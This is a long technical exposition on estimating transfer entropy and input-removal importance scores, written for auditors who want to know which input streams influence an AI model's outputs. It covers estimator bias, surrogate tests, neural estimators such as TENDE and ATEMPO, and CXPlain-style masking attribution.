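Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, attributes the overestimate to the usual formula, which leaves out the information needed to specify the joint frequencies of the symbols. The amount omitted is large when the log is short or there are many symbols. His "reduced" transfer entropy accounts for this information and allows a significance test without simulations.

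### How much history to include

Using one step of history keeps the bias small, but it can create false positives that more data won't remove. Suppose each output repeats the output from two steps earlier with probability 0.9. Each input is a copy of the previous output, as when a user pastes the model's last answer into the next message, and has no effect on what the model outputs. With one step of history, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits, because the last input is a copy of the output from two steps back, which that history leaves out. Conditioning on two steps of output history reduces the transfer entropy to 0.

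Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that an inadequate description of the past can reverse the apparent direction of transfer. But each binary step added to the output's history doubles the bias, and the test's loss of power is just as serious. Suppose a real link carries 0.001 bits from the last input to the output, and the auditor has 10,000 steps of data. With one step of history, the chi-squared test detects the link more than nine times in ten. With five steps of each history, even a correctly calibrated test detects it only about one time in ten.

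One way to choose the history length is to add steps of the output's own past until they stop improving the prediction of its next value. A plug-in estimate doesn't work for this because its bias makes every extra step look useful. Lizier used a bias-corrected estimator on Schreiber's recordings of a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing, and the score peaked at two steps for both series. Barnett and Bossomaier suggest standard model selection criteria, such as Akaike's, which penalise extra parameters.

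The useful past values may not be the most recent ones. *Non-uniform state space reconstruction and coupling detection* (Vlachos and Kugiumtzis, 2010) builds the history one value at a time from all the series, each time adding the past value that most increases the information about the future. It stops when another value adds almost nothing, for example when the information without that value is more than 95% of the information with it. This avoids an exhaustive search, which would have to compare 27,405 combinations to choose four past values from three series with ten candidates each.

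For some outputs no finite history is enough. Santana and Ferreira (2026), in *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains*, give the example of a binary series in which the chance of a 1 is 2/5 if the last 1 was an odd number of steps ago and 1/3 if even. The last 1 can be arbitrarily far back. They still prove bounds on how far a plug-in estimate is likely to be from the true value. Their conditions include that the influence of the past fades exponentially and that every symbol keeps some minimum probability whatever came before. A language model that always picks its most probable token violates the second condition, because every other token then has probability 0.

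### Nearest neighbours for continuous data

Sensor readings and the values inside a neural network are continuous, so exact values almost never repeat and frequencies are of no use. Sorting the values into bins allows counting, but then the score depends on the bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, instead used the distances between data points, with small neighbourhoods where points are dense and large ones where they are sparse. Frenzel and Pompe extended the method to conditional mutual information, which covers transfer entropy. It has four steps:

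1. For each time t, form a point from the input's past A⁻, the output's past Y⁻ and the present output Yₜ.
2. Find the distance from this point to its K-th nearest neighbour, taking the distance between two points to be their largest difference in any coordinate.
3. Count the other points closer than that distance when one compares only Y⁻, then only A⁻ and Y⁻, then only Yₜ and Y⁻. Call these counts n(Y⁻), n(A⁻,Y⁻) and n(Yₜ,Y⁻).
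4. Average over all points:

T = ψ(K) + ⟨ψ(n(Y⁻) + 1) − ψ(n(A⁻,Y⁻) + 1) − ψ(n(Yₜ,Y⁻) + 1)⟩ nats

The angle brackets denote the average. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and it corrects the error from taking logarithms of small counts.

Witter and Houghton (2024) present a simpler estimator in *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information*. In their illustration, 22 points, including the one under study, have a similar value of the condition. Of these, 6 also have a similar input, 9 have a similar output, and 4 have both. If input and output were unrelated, one might expect an overlap of 6 × 9/22, or about 2.5 points. The actual overlap is 1.63 times as large, so this point contributes ln 1.63, or 0.49 nats, to the average.

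That figure is too high, because the point under study always belongs to both groups. Allowing for this, chance alone gives an average overlap of 2.9. Witter and Houghton calculate the average effect of chance exactly and subtract it, then choose the neighbourhood size that gives the highest corrected estimate. When the true information is low, this choice favours sizes at which noise raises the estimate, so the result is still too high. This bias makes the estimator a risky choice for an auditor who hopes to show that a stream contributes nothing. It does have the advantage of needing only a distance between data points, not coordinates.

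Kraskov and colleagues found that, apart from random fluctuation, their estimate was zero for independent variables in every case they tried. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis tested the conditional version on samples of 4,096 and 8,192 Gaussian data points and found almost no bias with up to eight conditioning variables. The corresponding estimates of plain mutual information had large biases in both directions, and doubling the data barely reduced them. These results favour estimating transfer entropy in one calculation, as in the formula above, over subtracting one estimate of mutual information from another.

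The best number of neighbours K depends on the purpose of the estimate. The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. Runge (2017) explains in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* that a larger K makes this assumption less accurate, which increases the bias, but also averages out more noise. Lizier reports that estimates are fairly stable from K = 4 upwards. Runge recommends setting K to between 10% and 20% of the number of data points (100 to 200 for 1,000 points) when testing whether any link exists, because noise matters more than bias in that test.

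Nearest-neighbour estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the choice of K. If the input and output are each one number per step, the points have 3 coordinates with one step of each history and 11 with five. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube, a box that holds four of them has sides 7% as long as the cube's in 3 dimensions, but 49% as long in 11. The estimator then treats very different inputs as similar and can miss a strong link. It also treats very different output histories as similar, so conditioning no longer removes their influence, which can create a false link. For data such as images, which contain thousands of numbers each, researchers have turned to neural estimators.

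Logs of AI models often combine categories with continuous values, such as a user's menu choice and a sensor reading. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts the nearest-neighbour method to such data. Logs also often contain rare events that matter more than their frequency suggests. In *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy*, Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues (2026) studied a generalised transfer entropy with a setting, α, that gives rare events more weight when it is below 1 and gives ordinary transfer entropy when it equals 1. They tested the entropy estimates used in the calculation on a three-dimensional normal distribution. A thousand points were enough for accurate estimates when α was above 1, but even a million were too few when α was below 0.5.

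### Surrogate data

Nearest-neighbour estimates have no known distribution when the series are unrelated, and the chi-squared distribution doesn't fit count-based estimates when the counts are sparse. The usual alternative is to make surrogate data, which are copies of the log altered to break the link between input and output, and estimate transfer entropy on each copy. The p-value is the share of copies whose estimate is at least as high as the original log's.

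A valid copy must break only the link under test. Ideally, it preserves the input's own behaviour, the output's dependence on its past, and the relation between the input's past and the output's past. Common methods differ in how close they come to this ideal.

| Method | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single input values | The frequency of each value | The input's order in time and its links to the output's past and present |
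| Shuffle whole input histories | The sequence within each history | The links to the output's past and present |
| Shift the input in time | The input's values and nearly all of its order | Its alignment with the output's past and present |
| Swap inputs between steps with similar output histories | Most of the link to the output's past | The link to the present output, and the input's order in time |

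Lizier rules out shuffling single values when the input's history is longer than one step, because this produces histories that the real input would never have. Time shifts avoid this problem. Seif and Zarei combined them with the nearest-neighbour estimator in their study of coupled oscillators, *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026). They treated a score as significant if fewer than 5% of the shifted copies scored at least as high. Shifts work poorly for a strictly periodic input, since a shift by a whole period restores the original alignment.

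Time shifts and full shuffles also break the link between the input and the output's past. In a chat that link is strong, because users respond to earlier answers. Runge simulated 1,000 points from two variables that were related only through the condition. Fully shuffled copies scored too low, so the test too often found a significant link beyond the condition.

His remedy was to swap inputs only between points with similar values of the condition. In his tests, the false positive rate was close to the intended one when each point could swap with its 5 to 10 nearest neighbours. With three or fewer neighbours, the shuffled copies stayed so similar to the original that the test missed real links. For discrete data, the auditor can swap inputs between steps with exactly the same output history, as long as each history occurs often enough.

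Surrogates can also correct the size of a score. Effective transfer entropy is the estimate from the original log minus an estimate from shuffled data, usually averaged over many shuffles. Tabachová and colleagues recommend it. They list the power spectrum among the properties that shuffling may preserve, but a full shuffle destroys it along with the order of the values.

For the coin flips with five steps of history and N = 1,000, the subtraction works well because the plug-in estimate and the shuffled baseline both average 0.61 bits, leaving a difference of about zero. But the subtraction assumes that the bias is the same when there is a link. Suppose the output copies the last input exactly. The true transfer entropy is then 1 bit, and the plug-in estimate is about 0.98 bits. The shuffled data still give 0.61 bits, so the effective transfer entropy is only 0.37 bits. A large baseline is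 therefore a sign that the history is too long for the data, and subtracting it does not reliably correct the estimate.

### Repeated values, drift and many streams

A log of 1,000 steps may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Suppose a model with no memory copies stream B to its output, while the auditor tests an unrelated stream A. Both streams are binary and keep the same value for ten steps at a time. Since the model has no memory, the auditor does not condition on the output's past and calculates the mutual information between A and the output. The log then consists of 100 independent pairs, each repeated ten times. The bias is ten times what the formula gives for N = 1,000, and a chi-squared test at the 5% level gives a false positive in a little over half of such logs.

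Shuffling single values of A gives the same false result, because it breaks up the runs of ten. Shifting A in time keeps the runs intact and gives a much better comparison. Conditioning on B also helps, because B fully explains the output here.

All of these estimates pool observations from different times, which makes sense only if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose input and output are unrelated, but each equals 1 in 90% of steps in the first half of the log and in 10% of steps in the second half. A change of users and a model update on the same day could cause this. Pooling the halves gives a transfer entropy of 0.091 bits with one step of history, however long the log is, because the previous input helps to predict which half a step belongs to. Time shifts do not solve the problem, because they separate the change in the input from the change in the output, and most shifted copies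 therefore score lower than the original.

If the auditor knows when the change happened, estimating transfer entropy separately before and after it removes the false score. Wibral and colleagues describe a more general solution: repeat the whole process many times and compare the same moment across repetitions. They note that this is often impossible for a brain but feasible for artificial systems, which researchers can run again.

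Testing many streams causes false positives even if each test is sound. With 20 unrelated streams and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% if the tests are independent. Lizier recommends a correction, such as Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 streams the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the auditor needs at least 400 surrogates to measure a p-value that small. Trying several history lengths and reporting the best result also adds to the number of tests.

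### Why a test cannot show that a stream is unused

A non-significant score may mean only that the log was too short, as with the 0.001-bit link that a five-step history nearly always missed. Continuous data pose a more basic problem. A test of whether two variables are independent given a third is valid at the 5% level if it gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are conditionally independent. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that when the third variable is continuous, any valid test detects every real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing, whatever the sample size.

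The proof works by storing one variable in the later decimal places of another. Suppose the output's past is 0.4713 and the input is 0.82. Changing the output's past to 0.471382 barely alters the data, but that value now contains the input, so the input adds no further information. This method can turn any distribution with a real link into one with no link that produces almost identical data. A test that detects the link in the original data will also report one in the altered data, where none exists.

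Such distributions are contrived, and tests can work if the auditor is willing to assume they don't occur. Runge's method, for instance, relies on inputs having similar distributions at points with similar conditions. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts the input and the output from the condition and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. For long logs, the test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough and some milder assumptions hold. But it misses any link that leaves the errors uncorrelated on average, as when the output depends on the input's magnitude but not its sign. An auditor who reports that a stream is unused should therefore also report the test's assumptions and the smallest link it would probably have detected.

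The theorem does not apply if the conditioning variable takes only a few values, because the auditor can then test separately within each value. Text is discrete, but a long chat history rarely occurs twice, so this is little help in practice.

Shah and Peters also note that the problem disappears if the tester knows the input's distribution given the condition. An auditor who assigns photographs to questions at random knows that distribution. Reassigning the photographs by the same random procedure produces surrogates that give a valid test, however complicated the questions are.

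## Neural estimators tested on simulated series

Nearest-neighbour estimates of transfer entropy get worse as the number of dimensions grows, so researchers have trained neural networks to estimate it instead. A network can learn which parts of a large input matter, but its estimate depends on how well the training went. These estimates can be checked on simulated series, because the rule that generates the series determines the true transfer entropy. *AGM-TE* (Kornai, Silva and Nikolaou, 2025) tested estimators on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) compared its own estimator with five others on two systems from that benchmark.

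### Two systems with known answers

The first system is a linear Gaussian pair:

Aₜ = a·Aₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = b·Yₜ₋₁ + c·Aₜ₋₁ + noise

The output Y never affects A, so the transfer entropy from Y to A is 0. The transfer entropy from A to Y is half the Granger value. In the largest tests, the true transfer entropy from A to Y was 0.128 nats, so leaving out A raises the error variance of the best forecast of Y by 29%.

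The second, which Galeano Muñoz and colleagues call the joint system, has a threshold θ. A and Z are independent series of standard normal values, and

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₁ if Yₜ₋₁ < θ

Yₜ = ρ·Aₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·Zₜ₋₁ if Yₜ₋₁ ≥ θ

The output is standard normal in both cases, so its own past does not help to predict it. The past only determines whether the input gets through. When it does, knowing A reduces the variance of Y from 1 to 1 − ρ², which is worth −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. This happens on a share 1 − Φ(θ) of steps, where Φ(θ) is the probability that a standard normal value is below θ. Therefore

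T(A→Y) = −½ (1 − Φ(θ)) ln(1 − ρ²)

With a threshold of θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the input affects the output on 30.9% of steps and provides 0.830 nats each time, so the transfer entropy is 0.256 nats. With θ = 0, it is 0.415 nats. The text of *TENDE* gives the threshold as 0.5, but the true values in its tables match a threshold of 0. A linear Granger test would find only 0.113 of the 0.415 nats, because it fits one average slope to all steps, whether or not the input affects the output.

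### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

Mutual information measures how far real pairs of A and Y differ from pairs matched at random. The usual measure of such a difference between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). A formula by Donsker and Varadhan gives a lower bound on it for any bounded function f:

D(P‖Q) ≥ (average of f over P) − ln (average of eᶠ over Q)

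MINE, the mutual information neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018, uses a neural network as f. Training adjusts the network to maximize the right-hand side, with real pairs as P and shuffled pairs as Q. Suppose A is a fair random bit and Y copies it. If f is 3 for matching pairs and 0 for mismatched pairs, the bound is 3 − ln((e³ + 1)/2), or 0.645 nats. As f increases for matching pairs, the bound approaches the true mutual information of 0.693 nats.

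Galeano Muñoz and colleagues estimated transfer entropy by running MINE twice and subtracting one mutual information from the other. DINE, an estimator of directed information that Tsur and colleagues describe, also subtracts one estimate from another, using a recurrent network for each. One network learns to distinguish the real output from a random draw given the input so far and the output's past, and the other does the same given only the output's past. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) replaces the recurrent networks with transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Its definition of transfer entropy includes the present input, so it estimates one term of Massey's sum.

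True transfer entropy is never negative, but a difference between two estimates can be negative when the network with more inputs falls further short of its target than the other network. For the same reason, the difference is not a lower bound on transfer entropy, even though each estimate is built from a lower bound. Tsur and colleagues add that DINE converges to the true value as the data grow but has no guarantee for any finite sample.

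### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that some guarantees are out of reach for any method. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number that is at most the true mutual information with probability 0.99, whatever the distribution. Then for N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96, that number is no more than

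2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The proof uses the fact that when N draws of a variable contain no repeats, the variable might have on the order of N² values or vastly more. With on the order of N² values, its entropy is around 2 ln N. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a cautious method has to allow for the possibility that mutual information is no higher than about 2 ln N.

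In estimators based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, rare events can dominate the average of eᶠ. Suppose f is 20 on every real pair and 0 on every shuffled pair in a sample of 10,000. The estimate is then 20 nats. But if one in 10,000 shuffled pairs in the full distribution has an f of 20, the correct bound is about 9.2 nats, the natural log of the sample size. A sample of that size has more than a one in four chance of containing no such pair. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

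The limit does not matter for some audits, since a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.69 nats, far below it. But DINE and TREET calculate even a small result by subtracting one divergence from another, and both may be large. Suppose an output consists of 35 independent standard normal numbers, and the random draws are uniform between −4 and 4 in each dimension. Each divergence is then about 23 nats even if the input has no effect, so both networks have to estimate about 23 nats accurately to reveal a link of 0.4 nats.

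### Comparing two forecasters

A second family of estimators trains two models that give probabilities for the next output, one with the input's past and one without. Each model's average log loss, or cross-entropy, estimates the output's remaining uncertainty, and the difference between the two losses is the estimated transfer entropy. This is Granger's comparison with log loss in place of error variance. AGM-TE works this way and can condition on other streams. The neural joint entropy estimator, NJEE, predicts categories, so continuous values have to be binned first. AGM-TE avoids binning by assuming a particular form for the distributions. A language model already gives probabilities for its next output, so these can sometimes replace a trained estimator.

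Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the true entropy, and McAllester and Stratos show that a model's true loss can be measured with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, provided the loss is bounded. The difference between two such upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so their limit on lower bounds does not apply to it. However, the gap between each model and the best possible forecaster is unknown. The estimate is too low if the model given the input fails to use it, and too high if the model without the input is poorly trained.

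McAllester and Stratos tested estimators on two sets of 128 Gaussian variables with a known mutual information of 106.3 nats. The difference of cross-entropies gave 104.2 nats and MINE gave 34.6, although they had tuned every method knowing the true value. They then applied the difference of cross-entropies to news articles and estimated that related pairs shared 120 bits and shuffled pairs −2.4 bits. The negative value probably arose because the model given an unrelated article predicted slightly worse than the model given none.

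### Removing noise with and without the input

TENDE belongs to a third family, based on diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. It adds random noise to the present output at many different strengths and trains a network to predict the noise. From that prediction one can calculate the score, which is the direction in which the probability of the output rises fastest. If the input's past carries information about the output, the score changes when the network receives it. The transfer entropy is

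T(A→Y) = ∫ ½ g(s)² E‖score(Yₛ | A⁻, Y⁻) − score(Yₛ | Y⁻)‖² ds

where Yₛ is the output after noise has been added up to stage s, E is an average over the data, and g(s) sets how fast the noise grows. The formula ignores a remainder that becomes negligible once the noise has swamped the output. One network supplies both scores, with a marker telling it whether the input's past is present or withheld.

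This version of TENDE cannot return a negative value, because it averages a square. Errors that affect both scores equally cancel out, but any other random error adds to the square, so estimates for unrelated series tend to be above zero, as they do with estimates from counts. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also tested three versions that subtract one estimate from another and can go negative. They correctly note that the limit of McAllester and Stratos does not apply to their method because it does not produce a bound, but this also means that a TENDE estimate comes without a guarantee.

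### Results in 70 dimensions

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues averaged each result over five runs, generating new data and retraining the network each time. With two one-dimensional series, TENDE's estimates approached the true values as the series grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers then made the problem harder, either by adding dimensions of pure noise, which leave the transfer entropy unchanged, or by stacking independent copies of the system, which multiply the transfer entropy by the number of copies.

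The table gives average estimates in nats for tests with 70 dimensions, 35 for each series. The tests used 10,000 steps except where noted. The TENDE column shows results from the version that averages a square, and "reverse" means from output to input.

| Test | True value | TENDE | AGM-TE | MINE | Nearest neighbours | TREET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pair with noise dimensions | 0.128 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −1.53 |
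| The same, reverse | 0 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.02 |
| Threshold system with noise dimensions | 0.415 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −3.52 |
| The same, reverse | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −2.60 |
| 35 copies of the threshold system | 14.53 | 6.94 | 6.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.63 |
| The same, 50,000 steps | 14.53 | 10.86 | 6.50 | 1.24 | 1.00 | −1.08 |

The nearest-neighbour method missed the link almost completely when the other dimensions were noise. An auditor relying on it would have concluded that the input had no effect. MINE's estimates were about half the true value for the Gaussian pair and about a third for the threshold system. These true values are far too small for the limit on guaranteed bounds to explain the shortfall, which may instead come from how the network trained. TREET's estimates were all negative, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 3.2 nats. Galeano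 Muñoz and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings, and TREET's training became numerically unstable on the longest series. Careful tuning might have improved its results.

TENDE did best on the threshold system, but its estimate for the Gaussian pair with noise was twice the true value, and MINE's was closer. TENDE's estimates for links that don't exist also grew when the system had many real links. With 35 copies of the Gaussian pair, it gave 0.39 nats in the reverse direction, where the true value is 0.

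More data helped TENDE much more than the other methods. With five times as many steps, TENDE's estimate for the stacked threshold system rose from 48% to 75% of the true value, while AGM-TE's fell slightly. This suggests that AGM-TE was limited by its assumed form, since it gave the most accurate estimate for the stacked Gaussian pair.

### One network for every history length

TENDE needs a separate training run for every choice of history lengths. Each run takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU for both directions between two one-dimensional series. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that one run covers every choice. During training, it randomly varies how many past steps of each series the network receives, and also gives the network the position in the recording. The trained network can then estimate transfer entropy at any history length and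 any time. Subtracting the estimate for k − 1 input steps from the estimate for k gives the information that the k-th step back adds, which shows how long the input takes to affect the output.

They compared ATEMPO with eight other methods, six of which give estimates in nats. On seven simulated systems with known transfer entropy, the average errors relative to the true value were:

| Method | Average error |
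|---|---|
| ATEMPO | 8.3% |
| MINE | 11.9% |
| TENDE | 16.3% |
| CCMI (a classifier) | 24.0% |
| NJEE | 32.9% |
| PCMI (counts of symbols) | 55.1% |
| NPEET (nearest neighbours) | 56.0% |

Here MINE did better than TENDE, the reverse of most of the 70-dimensional results, so the ranking depends on the systems tested. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their systems are approximately Gaussian, with a single informative dimension.

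The nearest-neighbour method did better than TENDE when data were scarce. In three further systems, the delay between input and output changed from two steps to five halfway through a recording of 8,000 steps. Andrews and colleagues refitted both methods to windows of 125 steps. The nearest-neighbour method found the right delay in 68% of windows and TENDE in 11%. ATEMPO found it in every window, but it had trained on the whole recording. ATEMPO takes time as an input, so it can handle some drift if a single network can learn how the relationship changes.

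ATEMPO was also tested on simulated signals paired with written descriptions. It gave 0.52 nats for descriptions of what the signal would do next and 0.14 nats for irrelevant ones, which by design contain no information about the signal. An auditor who saw only the 0.14 might conclude that the irrelevant descriptions were weakly linked to the signal.

### How the series are encoded

Transforming each value with a reversible rule does not change the true transfer entropy, but it can change the estimate. Nearest-neighbour methods, for example, depend on distances, which such a rule may stretch or compress. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tried two rules, one that exaggerates large values and one that squeezes every value into the range 0 to 1. TENDE's estimates stayed close to the true value under both, while the nearest-neighbour estimates were inaccurate when the link between the series was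 strong.

In *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (June 2026), Finnigan reported that the way brain recordings are encoded affects how accurately neural networks predict transfer entropy. He turned each recording into symbols in two ways, one based on the signal's height and the other on the shape of the triangle formed by three successive readings, and trained identical networks on the symbols. For pairs of brain regions in a person whose data the networks had not seen, the average error was 0.0021 with triangles and 0.0034 with heights.

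The evidence is weak, however. The recordings came from only five people, and the true transfer entropy between their brain regions is unknown. Finnigan used count-based estimates as the correct answers and calculated them separately for each encoding, so the two networks had different targets. Most of the estimates he checked were no higher than surrogate data would give. The networks may therefore have learned to predict estimation bias, which depends on how often each symbol occurs, rather than a link between regions.

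### What the simulations leave out

Researchers who propose an estimator usually also choose the tests. Kornai and colleagues reported that AGM-TE performed best, while Galeano Muñoz and colleagues reported the best results for TENDE on part of the same benchmark. Andrews and colleagues reported the best results for ATEMPO on their own systems, but they did not include AGM-TE or TREET in the comparison.

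Recordings from nature cannot show which estimator is right, because the true transfer is unknown. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues applied TENDE to the sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing, and found two to three times more transfer from breathing to heart rate than in the other direction. They describe this as consistent with earlier work, but Schreiber had found more transfer from heart rate to breathing.

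Both systems in the TENDE benchmark are stationary, meaning that their probabilities do not change over time, and each step depends directly only on the one before. A chat log can break both conditions, since the topic drifts and an answer may depend on a much earlier message. Seventy dimensions is also far fewer than the thousands of activations in one layer of a large language model, and even with 50,000 steps TENDE underestimated the transfer entropy in the stacked threshold system by a quarter. Activations are often strongly correlated, which might make the task easier than 70 independent dimensions would suggest, but the benchmark does not test this. The benchmark also adds noise to every output, which keeps the true transfer entropy finite, whereas it may be infinite between the layers of a deterministic network.

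These tests measure only how accurate the estimates are. When inputs depend on one another, how well an input predicts the output can differ from how much it influences the output, even with a perfect estimator.

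## Scoring an input by the error its removal causes

An auditor who can run a model can remove one of its inputs and measure how much its error increases. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, turned this into a scoring method that works with any trained predictive model. They based it on Granger's definition of causality, although the method needs no time series. They count an input as a cause if the model's error is larger without it.

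Granger's definition assumes that the analysis includes every relevant variable and that causes come before effects. Schwab and Karlen argue that both assumptions hold for a model because its inputs always precede the output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else affects the output.

### From a masked input to a score

The method starts from an example whose correct answer, y, is known. It runs the model f on the full input X, then again with input i masked, and compares the errors:

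Δᵢ = L(y, f(X without i)) − L(y, f(X))

Here L is the loss used to grade the model, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Dividing each rise in error by the sum of all the rises gives the importances:

ωᵢ = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it has both a photograph and a question, 0.3 when the photograph is masked, and 0.6 when the question is masked. The error, measured as cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it rises by 1.10 nats without the photograph and by 0.41 nats without the question. Dividing each increase by their sum gives an importance of 73% for the photograph and 27% for the question.

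The importances would be the same if both rises in error were a hundred times smaller, so they don't show whether any input matters much. They can also fall below 0% or above 100% if removing an input reduces the error. For example, rises of 1 and −0.5 nats would give importances of 200% and −100%.

Schwab and Karlen mask an input by replacing it with zero, if zero has no special meaning, or with its average over the dataset. In text, they delete the word. Since a single pixel rarely affects the output, they mask small squares of an image. Their images had 196 squares each, so scoring one image took 197 runs of the model.

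Calculating these scores requires the correct answer, which may be unknown for a new input. Schwab and Karlen therefore train a second network to predict the importances from the input alone. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the calculated and predicted importances. The trained network can then predict importances for a new input without masking anything.

Training several such networks, each on examples drawn at random with replacement from the training set (a bootstrap ensemble), gives an estimate of uncertainty. The median prediction is the score, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval. The interval reflects disagreement among the networks but omits uncertainty about the choice of mask, because all the networks learn from importances calculated with the same mask.

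### The attentive mixture of experts

A year earlier, Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, built the same comparison into the model itself. Each input, or group of inputs, goes to its own small network, called an expert. A gate gives each expert's contribution cᵢ a weight aᵢ, and the output is Σ aᵢcᵢ. The weights are meant to show importance, but training for accuracy alone does not ensure that they do.

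Extra predictors supply the missing training signal. One receives the internal features of all the experts, and each of the others receives all but one expert's features. The rises in their errors, normalised as above, become targets for the weights. A setting α determines how much the training values matching these targets relative to accuracy:

total loss = (1 − α) × prediction loss + α × mismatch between weights and targets

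Training extra predictors, each without one input, is closer to Granger's comparison than CXPlain is, because each predictor learns to do as well as it can without that input. CXPlain masks an input to a model that may never have been trained without it, so some of the rise in error may occur because the masked input differs from the training data. But the extra predictors learn to predict the correct answer rather than the model's output.

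Schwab and colleagues tested the method on monthly demand for prescription items in England, with 585 input features in six groups. The weights matched their targets with an r² of 0.84, compared with 0.19 for a version trained for accuracy alone. With α at 0.04, the extra objective raised the average percentage error slightly, from 33.08% to 33.85%. These results show that the model can learn weights that match the targets, but they don't establish that the targets correctly describe influence.

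The gates also read the features of every expert, so an input with a weight of 0 can still change the output by shifting weight among the other inputs. Schwab and colleagues say that giving each input its own expert prevents information from leaking between inputs, but this is true of the contributions and not of the weights.

In another test, they classified five types of cancer from the activity of 100 genes in 801 people. They then searched the medical literature for evidence linking each method's ten top-ranked genes to the cancers. They found it for all ten genes from the mixture of experts and from a random forest, eight each from the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, seven from DeepLIFT, and only two from the mixture trained without the extra objective. This is evidence that the method finds biologically relevant genes, but a model may rely on a gene for reasons unrelated to known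 biology.

### How CXPlain compared with other methods

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras with 96.73% accuracy. For 100 test images in each task, they masked the pixels each method ranked highest, the top 10% for digits and the top 30% for animals. They then measured the change in the log odds of the classifier's output, expecting a better ranking to produce a larger change.

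On the digits, the best version of CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, the strongest competing method. On the animals, it did better than LIME, the strongest competing method on that task (p < 0.01). Two gradient-based methods, Simple Gradient and Integrated Gradients, did relatively poorly on both tasks. CXPlain was also much faster than LIME and SHAP, each of which ran the classifier on 10,000 altered copies of every image. That comparison excludes the one-time work of calculating the importances and training CXPlain's second network.

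This test intervenes on the input, which makes it stronger than asking whether a highlighted region looks sensible. But it favours CXPlain, which was trained on the same masking effects that the test measures. It also can't show whether the output changed because the classifier lost useful information or because the masked image looked strange.

The uncertainty estimates passed a similar test. Among the most influential pixels in 100 images of digits, those with wider intervals tended to have larger ranking errors. Five networks were enough for an ensemble's intervals to do significantly better than random ones, and larger ensembles did better still. Another trial, on a random forest that classified the sentiment of tweets, produced only examples for readers to judge by eye.

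### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose inputs A and B are always the same bit, and the correct answer is that bit. One model outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if A is 1 and 0.1 otherwise, regardless of B. Another outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if either input is 1 and 0.1 otherwise. The two models behave identically on all real data, so we can't tell them apart from any log, as with the duplicate streams in the small logic systems.

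The table shows the rise in error, in nats, when both bits are 1 and the mask is 0. Instead of the model, the last row uses new predictors trained on the remaining inputs, as the mixture of experts does.

| What is tested | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only A | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0 |
| Model that responds to either | 0 | 0 | 2.197 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
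| Newly trained predictors | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

Masking correctly shows that the first model uses only A. In the second model, each input scores 0 when removed alone because the other still triggers the output. CXPlain's normalisation then divides zero by zero. Training new predictors gives both inputs a score of 0, whichever model the auditor is studying, because each predictor can learn to use the remaining copy.

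Removing both inputs together shows that the second model depends on the pair. But the auditor has to know which inputs to group, and an image with 196 squares has 19,110 possible pairs.

The Shapley value, from game theory, removes the need to choose which inputs to group together by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be removed. In the second model, removing A first adds no error and removing it after B adds 2.197 nats, so the average is 1.099. The Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing every input. An exact calculation for 196 squares would need about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so researchers estimate the average from a sample.

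*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies methods by choices such as what counts as a missing input and what replaces it. It describes occlusion, which masks one part of an input and records the change in output, as a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", because occlusion considers removal only from the complete input. CXPlain also scores each input by removing it from the complete input, but it records the change in error instead of output.

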